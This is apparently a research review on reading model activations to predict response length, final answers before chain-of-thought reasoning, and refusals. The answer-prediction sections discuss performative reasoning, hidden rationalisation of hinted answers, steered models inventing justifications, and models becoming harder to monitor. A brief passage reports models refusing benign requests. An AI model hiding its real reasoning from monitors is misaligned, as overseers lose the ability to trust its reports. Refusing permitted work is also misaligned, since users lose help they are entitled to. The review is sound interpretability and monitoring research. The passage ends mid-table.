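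The discarded responses are the most important ones for a server to identify. The OpenThoughts-1k results show how well a probe separates a 300-token response from an 800-token one, but not whether it could have identified the third of prompts whose responses passed the limit. A yes-or-no probe for whether a response will pass the limit would address this, and it could also use the truncated responses, since their exact length wouldn't matter.

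The cut-off can also distort the predictions for prompts that remain. For example, a model might respond to a prompt with 900 tokens half the time and 1,300 tokens the other half. The prompt enters the data only when the response is the short one, so a probe trained on such prompts learns to predict 900, although the average is 1,100. The test set is missing the same long responses, so the mistake doesn't show up in the reported error.

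Wen and colleagues set a higher limit of 2,048 tokens and also excluded anything longer. Xie and colleagues, however, tested on a collection of story prompts in which the longest sequence exceeds 17,000 tokens. Entropy-guided pooling had an MAE of 196 tokens there, compared with 211 for the next best method. An average error that small implies that most of the texts were far shorter than the longest, and it doesn't show how the methods perform on the very long ones.

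### Reasoning models and problem difficulty

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before their answer, so predicting response length matters more for serving them. The models tested in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* averaged about 3,000 to 4,300 reasoning tokens on a standard set of 500 MATH problems. They included versions of Qwen with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ. The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activation at the marker that opens the chain of thought, before any reasoning. On held-out MATH problems, the correlations exceeded 0.8 for models across this range of sizes and reached 0.85 for a version of Llama 8B with the same kind of training.

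A correlation can be converted into an approximate error. If a linear prediction has a correlation of *r* with the true length, the standard deviation of its errors is √(1 − r²) times that of the lengths. For a correlation of 0.8 this factor is 0.6, so even when a probe ranks problems well, its errors have 60% of the spread of the lengths. If the errors and lengths have distributions of roughly the same shape, Merzouk and colleagues' ratios of 0.57 to 0.88 correspond to correlations of about 0.82 down to 0.47. Their results on MATH correspond to about 0.65 to 0.73, somewhat below the correlations for the reasoning models. Their cut-off narrows the range of lengths, which may explain part of the difference.

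In earlier work, Dong and colleagues predicted length best from the middle layers, but in the reasoning models the predictions improved with depth, towards the layers that later token positions can use least.

Harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, so a probe that detected only difficulty could score well. MATH sorts its problems into five levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the levels are equally common and their responses average 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. If lengths within each level have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, a predictor that uses only the level would have a correlation of 0.82 with the actual lengths. With a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, the correlation would be 0.58. The main experiments include no such predictor, so the headline correlation could come largely from difficulty.

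The paper's other results make that more plausible. The researchers averaged the activations for problems at each difficulty level and subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the others. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99 (1 means identical directions) in the layers that agreed best. The vectors grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens. When the researchers gave the average of these vectors to the length probe, it predicted additional tokens in most cases. They conclude that the length predictions rely largely on these vectors, which come entirely from differences between difficulty levels.

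The researchers also tried the probe outside maths. They took 100 everyday requests and altered each one with an attack designed to provoke needless reasoning. The probe predicted much longer reasoning for the altered requests. This shows that it responds to more than the features of competition problems. But the attack changes the text of the request, and the altered version may just look harder.

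An accurate length prediction is just as useful to a server if it is based on problem difficulty. But the distinction between difficulty and length is central to the claim that a model sets the amount of reasoning in advance, because a model could represent that a problem is hard without representing how many tokens it will take. A better test would measure the correlation among problems of the same difficulty level. If the probe still separated long chains of thought from short ones, it would have to be using information finer than the five levels.

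### A model that drafts the whole text at once

Probes are necessary because ordinary language models have no draft of the response to inspect. DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google DeepMind, produces a draft that can be inspected. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the model starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, usually over 12 to 16 steps. The first step produces a rough draft of the whole block, and the point where the text stops gives an estimate of the length without a probe. Later steps can still change any token, including the stopping point. The model writes responses longer than 256 tokens one block at a time, so for these the first draft can show at most that the response will not end within the first block.

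## How much of the error is due to chance in generation?

When a model samples, the same prompt might get a response of 400 tokens on one run and 550 on the next. A predictor that uses only the prompt gives the same estimate both times, so it must be wrong at least once. This variation sets a minimum average error that even a larger or better-trained predictor can't go below.

For MAE, the best single estimate is the prompt's median response length. Raising an estimate by one token adds a token of error for every shorter response and removes one for every longer response, so the error is lowest when half the responses fall on each side. The floor is the average distance between the response lengths and that median. If five runs give 400, 480, 500, 550 and 820 tokens, the median is 500 and the floor is 98 tokens.

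### Deriving the floor

*On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats response length as a stopping time, the position where the model first emits a stop marker. For Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation (σ) of length was typically about 15% of the mean. It would be about as large as the mean if the chance of stopping were the same at every token. For one prompt with a mean length of 1,946 tokens, that chance instead rose from almost zero to almost one over roughly 350 tokens.

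The researchers therefore model a response as a series of segments, such as sentences, list items or reasoning steps. If there are *M* segments, the length is:

Y = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_M

Both the segment lengths and the number of segments vary between runs. If segments have mean length *m* and variance *v*, and there are *n* of them on average, then:

σ² = n × v + m² × Var(M)

Suppose segments average 20 tokens with a standard deviation of 10, and responses average 50 segments with a standard deviation of 7. The mean response length is then 1,000 tokens, and its variance σ² is 5,000 + 19,600, so σ is about 157 tokens. The second term, about four fifths of the variance, comes from variation in the number of segments.

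Shi and colleagues prove that response length tends towards a normal distribution, as sums of many independent quantities do. However, their proof assumes that the number of segments is roughly normal, and this number causes most of the variation in length. The theorem therefore explains less than it seems to, and the case for a normal distribution depends on measured lengths.

If the lengths for a prompt are normal, two limits follow. The lowest possible MAE is:

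σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

The largest possible share of predictions within τ tokens of the actual length is:

2Φ(τ/σ) − 1

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For σ = 150, the floor is about 120 tokens. For τ = 100, Φ(0.67) is about 0.75, so at most about 50% of predictions can be within 100 tokens. For 90% of predictions to be that close, σ would have to be 61 or less.

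### The test on Qwen3-32B

Shi and colleagues generated 200 responses to each of 300 ShareGPT prompts with Qwen3-32B, using its recommended sampling settings. They needed that many responses to estimate σ, the standard deviation of a prompt's response lengths, to within about 10%. The average σ was 162 tokens, and a tenth of the prompts had a σ above 300. The floor on prediction error, averaged over all the prompts, was 129.5 tokens.

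They then trained several kinds of predictor on the activations from about 18,000 other prompts, with one response per prompt. The best, a small neural network that took the last token's activations from all layers, had an MAE of 168 tokens. Its predictions were within 100 tokens of the actual length 48.6% of the time, compared with a theoretical limit of 57.9%.

More elaborate designs did no better. Systems that combined four specialised networks had errors of 171 to 178 tokens, and networks that sorted responses into ranges of length had errors of 180 to 183. Repeated training runs of the same design varied by 4 to 6 tokens, so the differences among the best few designs mean little. These results suggest that the predictor's design matters little, but they don't show that the remaining error is all due to chance, because every design used activations from the same model and the same noisy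 training labels.

Entropy-guided pooling was the exception, with an error of 467 tokens. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also reports weak results for it in most tests. In that paper's version, the weights concentrated on a few early tokens, whose activations cannot reflect the rest of the prompt. Both groups implemented the method themselves, so their implementations may explain part of its poor performance.

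### Longer responses vary more

Within each model, σ grows with the prompt's mean response length, as the segment model predicts. If the number of segments varies by 15% from run to run, the length also varies by about 15%, which is more tokens in a long response than in a short one. Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line, σ = α × mean length + b, for six models on ShareGPT prompts. The last two columns below are calculated from their fits.

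| Model | α | b | Mean length | σ at the mean | Floor, as share of mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.204 | −1 | 555 | 112 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model | 0.116 | 148 | 676 | 226 | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 0.203 | 6 | 814 | 171 | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.149 | 27 | 908 | 162 | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.107 | 31 | 1,443 | 185 | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.168 | 12 | 1,480 | 261 | 14% |

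The lowest achievable MAE is about 89 tokens for Llama 3 8B and 208 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, so an MAE of 150 tokens would be poor for the first model and impossible for the second. For this reason, Shi and colleagues criticise benchmarks such as ForeLen for comparing errors across different models and datasets. They recommend reporting errors relative to length as well as in tokens. The reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, has a large σ even when its responses are short.

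Prompts with the same mean response length also differ in how much that length varies between responses. Lengths varied more than the line predicts for open-ended questions, and less for tightly specified tasks such as rewriting code with given variable names. The table shows no simple trend with model size, so it is a poor basis for estimating the spread in frontier models.

### Where the bell curve fails

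The normal distribution fits Shi and colleagues' data fairly well. The average distance from the mean was 0.783σ, close to the theoretical 0.798σ, and the share of responses near the mean was one or two percentage points higher than predicted. A perfect predictor could therefore do slightly better than the formulas imply. However, a sensitive statistical test rejected normality for nearly three quarters of the prompts, and response lengths had a longer tail on the long side for about 70% of prompts.

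The formulas are unreliable when there is a runaway response, one much longer than the others. Suppose 199 of 200 responses have exactly 500 tokens and one has 8,000. Then σ is about 529, and the formula gives a floor of 422 tokens for the average error. But always guessing 500 would give an average error of 37.5 tokens. One of the 300 ShareGPT prompts had such a runaway response. Measuring the average distance from the median directly avoids the problem because it doesn't assume any particular distribution.

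Other measurements differ on how common long tails are. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) used Llama 3 8B to generate 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On average, σ was 1.09 times the mean length, and the longest 1% of responses were at least 11 times as long as the median. Shi and colleagues found a σ of only about 0.2 times the mean for the same model on ShareGPT.

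To explain the long tails, the scheduling paper assumes that each response has a fixed chance of stopping at every token, but that this chance differs between responses. Suppose that half the responses to a prompt stop with a probability of 1 in 100 at each token and half with a probability of 1 in 1,000. After 500 tokens, about 99% of the responses still running have the lower probability, so the longer a response has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. In Shi and colleagues' model, by contrast, a response that has lasted unusually long is more likely to stop soon.

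Wang and colleagues also used LMSYS-Chat-1M and Llama 3 8B, but their results are closer to those of Shi and colleagues. For the typical chat prompt, response lengths differed from the median by about 33 tokens on average. Wang and colleagues included a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), which usually shortened responses and often made their length less variable in a separate test on coding problems. The system prompt may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not a fivefold difference in relative spread.

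### How close predictors come to the floor

Merzouk and colleagues measured the spread in response length on GSM8K, without assuming a normal distribution, by generating ten new responses to each of the 1,319 test problems with Llama 3.1 8B. A response's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average, and from the median of all ten by 30.0. The first figure is slightly too high because a median of nine responses is noisy, and the second is slightly too low because the median includes the response being compared.

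The probe's error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for a constant guess. Even a perfect predictor would have had an error of 30 to 35 tokens, because sampled responses to the same prompt vary in length. The probe therefore achieved 57% to 69% of the possible improvement. The variation in length depends on the sampling settings, and under greedy decoding it would be zero apart from rounding effects.

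Wang and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for two other models. The table shows errors in tokens, measured against single responses.

| Study | Model | Prompts | Floor | Predictor's error | Floor as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | ShareGPT | 130 | 168 | 77% |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 30–35 | 42 | 71–82% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 20 | 29 | 70% |
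| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 33 | 47 | 70% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 46 | 110 | 42% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 56 | 147 | 38% |

Chance in generation accounts for at least 70% of the error on school maths and about 40% on LMSYS-Chat-1M, where better predictors could still help considerably. Shi and colleagues' predictor came closer to the minimum possible error on ShareGPT, perhaps because they trained it on more than four times as many prompts.

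A predictor can misjudge mean lengths badly and still score close to the floor, because its own error and the random variation partly cancel. With σ = 150, a predictor that misses every prompt's mean by 100 tokens has an MAE of about 145, only 25 above the floor. Shi and colleagues' best predictor is 39 tokens above the floor. By their own inequality, this is the least it could be misjudging the mean lengths, though they describe it as the most. If every prompt had a σ of 162 and the predictor missed each mean by the same amount, that amount would be nearly 130 tokens.

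Wang and colleagues tested their length predictor on Qwen2.5's chat responses. Its error was 147 tokens against single responses and still 131 tokens against the median of 16 responses, which removes most of the chance variation.

Chance also affects training. When each training prompt has only one response, a prompt that usually gets 300 tokens may be labelled 700. Shi and colleagues suggest this is one reason their predictors' error stayed above the floor. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on the median of 16 responses per prompt. The average error, measured against each test prompt's median, fell from 66 to 61 tokens for Qwen and from 48 to 46 for Llama. That is an improvement of only 5% to 8% for 16 times as many training responses. When they held the total number of responses fixed, they got the best results on maths by using as many prompts as possible, with one response each.

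### Yes-or-no attributes

Chance in generation also limits how accurately attributes such as refusal can be predicted. If a model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, no predictor that uses only the prompt can be right more often than max(p, 1 − p). For p = 0.3, the best strategy is to predict compliance every time, which is right 70% of the time. The accuracy limit for a test set is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over its prompts.

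*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides data for estimating this limit. Larsen generated 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts with each of four models (7 to 12 billion parameters), using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the sampling is). When responses were classified as either refusals or non-refusals, the more common outcome for a prompt made up 97% of its responses on average, or 98% if partial answers also counted as refusals. Few prompts have close to a 50:50 chance of refusal, so chance limits accuracy much less for refusal than for length.

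These percentages are approximate. Using twenty responses tends to overstate the majority, since even a prompt with a true 50:50 split would show a majority of about 59% on average. Labelling errors make the majority look smaller. Larsen found 154 prompts for which Qwen2.5 7B gave the same response five times, word for word, and the model judging the responses labelled them inconsistently for nine of those prompts.

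Chance also limits the AUC. Suppose a model refuses each prompt in one half of a test set with probability 0.3 and each prompt in the other half with probability 0.7. A probe that predicted these probabilities exactly would have an AUC of only 0.70. A low AUC can therefore mean that the probe is poor or that the outcomes are close to random, and telling which requires sampling several responses to each prompt.

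Predicting the probability of a refusal is better than predicting only whether the model will refuse, because prompts with the same yes-or-no prediction can have very different probabilities. Prompts with refusal probabilities of 0.01 and 0.3 would both be labeled "will comply", but 1,000 attempts at each would produce about 10 refusals for the first and 300 for the second. Someone for whom an unexpected refusal would cause serious problems might want to act on the second prompt and ignore the first.

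One response per prompt is enough to test such probabilities if there are many prompts. Among prompts to which a probe assigns 0.3, the model should refuse about 30%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. If the true probability is 0.3, the expected score is 0.21 for a probe that predicts 0.3, 0.25 for one that predicts 0.5, and 0.30 for one that predicts 0.

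For length, the equivalent is to predict a distribution. The error of Wang and colleagues' predictor fell from 61 to 57 tokens on Qwen, and from 46 to 44 on Llama, when they trained it on the distribution of all 16 lengths instead of their median. The scheduling paper applied the idea to a server running Llama 3 8B, using a small language model to estimate the typical length and the spread from the prompt's text. The scheduler ranked requests by expected length plus a penalty for a long tail. Average delay per token was 0.67 seconds, compared with 1.55 for the best scheduler that used a single length score per request. Without the penalty, the delay was 0.75 seconds, so most of the gain came from better estimates of the expected length.

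## Can the final answer be read before the model reasons?

In Dong and colleagues' multiple-choice task, probes predicted an answer that came after a short explanation. Many models now write a much longer chain of thought first, and developers read it to learn how the model reached its answer. If a probe can predict the answer from the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, the written reasoning may not produce the answer.

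### Four yes-or-no tasks

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five small chat models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from clues about the order of objects. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers took the activation at the final colon.

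Their probe needs almost no training. For each layer, they averaged the activations for training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between its activation and w. If the average activations were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no", w would be their difference, (2, 0). A question with activation (2, 1) would then score 0.89 and one with activation (−1, 2) would score −0.45, so the probe would rank the first question as more likely to get a final answer of "yes".

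The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers randomised which letter meant "yes" in each question. They sorted the responses by meaning, so a probe that detected only which letter the model would choose would have done no better than guessing.

The table gives the range across the five models, except for accuracy, which is an average. The last two columns show how often answers changed when the researchers removed or corrupted the reasoning.

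| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Changed: reasoning removed | Changed: reasoning corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78% / 80% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 86% / 86% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.81–0.96 | 72% / 82% | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 69% / 78% | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It rounded to 1.000 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the anachronisms task, even though the model got 13% of the questions wrong. The probe couldn't have done this by tracking only the correct answer, so it must have predicted the model's mistakes too.

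Probes did worst on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues attribute this to the models working out these answers during the reasoning, which raised accuracy most on this task. Some results fit that explanation less well. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports questions, where the probes did much better. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained most from reasoning (65% to 90%) and also had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Chance may explain part of the 2B model's low AUC, because it was right only 62% of the time on a yes-or-no task and the researchers sampled its responses.

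### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct responses and altered the reasoning in two ways. In one test, they replaced it with three dots and had the model answer immediately. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it.

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. The two exceptions were Gemma 2 9B (52%) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (32%), both on sports questions. Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer usually doesn't depend on the written reasoning. But the test shows only that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, not that the answer already existed at the colon. On logical deduction, none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers changed, yet the probe's AUC was only 0.69. The model may have computed the answer over the few tokens after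 the dots, or the activation may have held it in a form that this probe couldn't read.

Corrupting the reasoning changed more answers, most of all on anachronisms, where the models barely needed their reasoning but followed a misleading version more than half the time. These findings are compatible because the model computes its final answer from both the question, which favours the early answer, and the reasoning. The early answer usually stands when the reasoning is missing, but reasoning that supports a different answer can outweigh it. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly". Because GPT-5 planted the mistakes, their test doesn't show how often a model's own reasoning overturns an early answer.

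They also tried one model trained specifically to reason, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC on this model was above 0.9 for anachronisms but considerably lower than on the chat models for the other three tasks, and steering along the probe's direction hardly changed the model's answers. They suggest that reasoning models do most of the computation that determines the answer during the chain of thought.

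### Larger models and harder questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They predicted the final answer in three ways at many points along each chain of thought. The first used an attention probe, which takes a learned weighted average of the activations so far. The second cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an answer. In the third, a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) predicted the answer from the text written up to that point.

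On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in one option was at least 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

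The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so the difference shrank much less on the harder questions. Part of the gap between probe and monitor comes from the experiment's design. The researchers told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to give no prediction until the text favoured an option, so it was bound to score badly at the beginning, when there was almost nothing to read.

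In Boppana and colleagues' study, an ordinary linear probe reached only 32% accuracy, compared with 88% for the attention probe. This doesn't conflict with Cox and colleagues' results, because Boppana and colleagues used a single probe for every position in the response, while Cox and colleagues built theirs for one position.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, report a conflicting result at the end of the prompt. Their linear-style probe on Qwen3.5-4B identified the eventual answer to MMLU questions 26.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. To check that the probe could work, they added an artificial answer signal to the activations. The probe recovered the answer 88% of the time even with the signal at a tenth of full strength. The model could still encode the answer in a form this probe doesn't detect. On artificial puzzles in which every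 candidate answer played the same role in the text, the probe was again at chance before the reasoning, although the model went on to solve 98.7% of them.

Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained to imitate it. At the start of the reasoning, their probes were at chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and most accurate for the full model. Frontier models may have early answers to much harder questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, with GPT-6 Astra solving competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

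### Tool calls and hints

The final answer can also be an action, such as calling a software tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and a list of tools, and predicted whether each model would call one. Linear probes at the end of the prompt had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs. Accuracy was lower about 5% of the way through the reasoning, but nearly perfect by the end. Predictions from the end of the prompt matched those from the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

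They then steered the models by adding the difference between the average "tool" and "no tool" activations to their activations. At the highest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. The reasoning often contained an invented justification. For example, Qwen3-4B was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Normally it explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it decided to set the volume to 100. Two AI judges agreed on how to categorize 58 of the responses in which steering had made this model call a tool, and 53 of those relied on invented facts, default values or user intentions. However, the researchers steered the model throughout the prompt and the response, so steering could have distorted the reasoning directly.

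*Why2Speak* (2026) found a different pattern in models that reason about whether to intervene in a situation. Before the reasoning, a probe could identify, about half the time, which of five types of situation the model faced, but probes could not detect the decision itself until late in the reasoning. In the tool benchmarks, the type of situation may nearly determine the decision, because a request that no available tool can handle should not lead to a tool call. An early signal for "no suitable tool" would then look like an early decision.

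Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for cases where a model's reasoning hides the cause of its answer. They gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A". They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and they excluded responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. Nonlinear probes applied before any reasoning predicted motivated responses with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82.

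A narrower test used only responses that ended on the hinted option, and the probes had to predict whether the model would have chosen that option without the hint. They did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the entire chain of thought. This requires some information about whether the hint matches the model's own preference, so the activations seem to contain an early answer as well as the hint. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the remaining errors. Either the probes missed some relevant information, or the model had not yet done the computation that would decide between its own answer and the hint.

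### Rationalisation or first guess?

These results could mean that the model has already settled on an answer and only rationalises it in its reasoning, or that the early signal is a first guess that the model can confirm or revise as it reasons. Each explanation probably holds for some questions. Rationalisation fits the hinted questions and many easy ones, while revision must be common wherever reasoning raises accuracy substantially.

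A high AUC before the reasoning doesn't establish whether the reasoning works out the answer or only justifies a first guess. Suppose a model's first guess on yes-or-no questions is right 90% of the time, and its reasoning then works out the answer from scratch with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes. Both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree 82% of the time even though the reasoning ignored the first guess. Esakkiraja and colleagues' figure of more than 80% agreement is therefore compatible with reasoning that works out the answer independently.

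Cases where the first guess and the final answer differ are more informative. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python 3 for which the probe first predicted the answer that is correct in Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the point where the difference between the versions came up in the reasoning. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were about half as common per step in DeepSeek-R1's consistently confident responses as in its others, which suggests that these behaviours often reflect real uncertainty.

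In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a single question: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there. Nine of the ten correct answers came with extended reasoning. Jo also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% on unrelated prompts. It also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive".

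These readings came after the reasoning, immediately before the recommendation, when a revised answer should already have been present. The model could still start from "walk" and sometimes reason its way to a different answer, but the oracle may have detected the influence of the short distance rather than the model's current answer. The oracle was also sensitive to wording. On activations that included the written recommendation to walk, it was right in 2 of 16 runs when Jo asked an open question and in 11 when the question named both options.

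Another difficulty, identified by Han and colleagues, is that a probe that seems to show a change of mind may be detecting the next option the model will mention. On their artificial puzzle, just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while another identified the final answer only 22% of the time. The problem didn't arise for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the final answer was easier to read than the next option, and probes could predict it well above the baseline before the reasoning had mentioned any option.

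Repeated sampling would be a cleaner test. The prompt-end activation is the same in every run, so if a model answers "yes" in 12 runs and "no" in 8, that activation cannot have determined the answer. Researchers could then swap reasoning between runs to see whether the answer changes with it. Unanimous answers are harder to interpret, because sound reasoning can reach the same conclusion every time even if the answer wasn't fixed beforehand. For those questions, researchers would need to alter the early signal only at the end of the prompt and check whether the reasoning restores the original answer.

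## Can a refusal be predicted before the model responds?

A refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, like many of the final answers that probes can predict before any reasoning, and the published scores for predicting refusal are even higher. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained linear probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether a model would refuse under greedy decoding. The probes' AUC was between 0.992 and 0.996 on seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. But a probe can score this high without detecting anything like a decision to refuse.

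### Harm, missing knowledge and refusal

A probe that seems to predict refusals may have detected that the request is harmful, that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or that the model is going to refuse. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives examples of the first two: a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, which counts as harmful, and a harmless question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. A model may refuse both requests, but it may also write the tutorial or invent an author. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains probes to distinguish refusing from inventing an answer.

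Models also refuse harmless requests that they could answer. Llama 3 8B declined a question about how to "strangle options", although a strangle is an ordinary options trading strategy. Emotional wording can make such refusals more common. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added emotional statements to benign requests without changing the task, and Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 17.2% to 21.4%.

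Many experiments cannot separate harm from refusal because they compare obviously harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones. If the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, the labels for harm and refusal are identical. Howard and colleagues trained their probes on a similar mixture, half harmful and half benign, so a probe that detected only harm would have scored well.

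Detecting harmful prompts and predicting refusals can give quite different results. The harm detector used for comparison also took activations at the last prompt token, but it was trained to identify harmful prompts rather than refusals. Its classifications differed from the model's behaviour under greedy decoding on 9% to 16% of prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. On JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with benign ones, they differed on a quarter to more than a third of prompts. The detector flagged most of the JailbreakBench prompts that the models went on to answer.

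### Stock openings give many refusals away

Refusals tend to start the same way. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit for dialogue research, reports that Llama 3 8B gave the token "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first word of its response to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with an average probability of 0.26. Because the model computes these probabilities from the prompt-end activation, a probe at that position can predict many refusals just by detecting that "I" comes next. Dong and colleagues excluded attributes that can be inferred from the next token, as refusal often can.

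A good test should therefore compare the probe with the next-token probabilities themselves. Miao and colleagues define a suitable measure, the first-token refusal margin. They choose one set of tokens that typically open refusals and an equally large set that typically open normal answers, and compute:

M = log Σ exp(gₜ) over refusal tokens − log Σ exp(gₜ) over compliance tokens

Here gₜ is the raw score (logit) that the model gives to token *t*. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the refusal tokens' total probability to the compliance tokens' total probability. If these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.15, the ratio is 4 and the margin is about 1.4. Computing the margin doesn't require training a probe, so a probe's AUC means little unless it exceeds the margin's.

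For an even stronger baseline, Howard and colleagues let each model write the opening of its greedy response and checked that opening against a list of known refusal phrases. Qwen2.5 7B began 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests with "I'm sorry, but I". Across all the test prompts, the phrase list missed between 2.5% and 20% of refusals, depending on the model. Most of these opened with deflection, pushback or unusual wording.

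These missed refusals are the most useful cases for judging a probe. Across six of the seven models, with 500 prompts each, the phrase list missed 140 refusals. The probes identified 56 of them without mistaking any normal answer for a refusal, but the researchers had chosen the probes' thresholds on the same prompts, which inflates the result. For the seventh model, Llama 3.1 8B, no threshold was precise enough. Still, the activations must contain some information about refusal beyond the stock phrases. Part of that information could be the harmfulness of the request.

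Howard and colleagues also argue that the refusal appears in the activations before its wording does. They applied the model's output step to intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, and found that "sorry" became Qwen2.5's top prediction only at layer 22 or 23 of 28. However, the probe they selected for that model used layer 22, so its high AUC does not show that the refusal was readable before "sorry" became the top prediction.

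### Reading at two positions

Researchers can separate harm from refusal only by using requests where the two don't coincide. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. The researchers took activations from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's text and at the last template token. Either activation can reflect the whole request, because the model has processed all of it by that point.

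At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and those of harmless requests that it accepted. These averages are the centres of two clusters. The score for a new activation *h* is the difference between its cosine similarities to the centres:

s(h) = cos(h, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(h, μ(accepted harmless))

For example, an activation with similarities of 0.80 and 0.65 would score 0.15. The positive score places it with the refused harmful requests. The researchers then computed the average score for the mismatched requests, with these results:

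| Request | Cluster at the user's last token | Cluster at the last template token |
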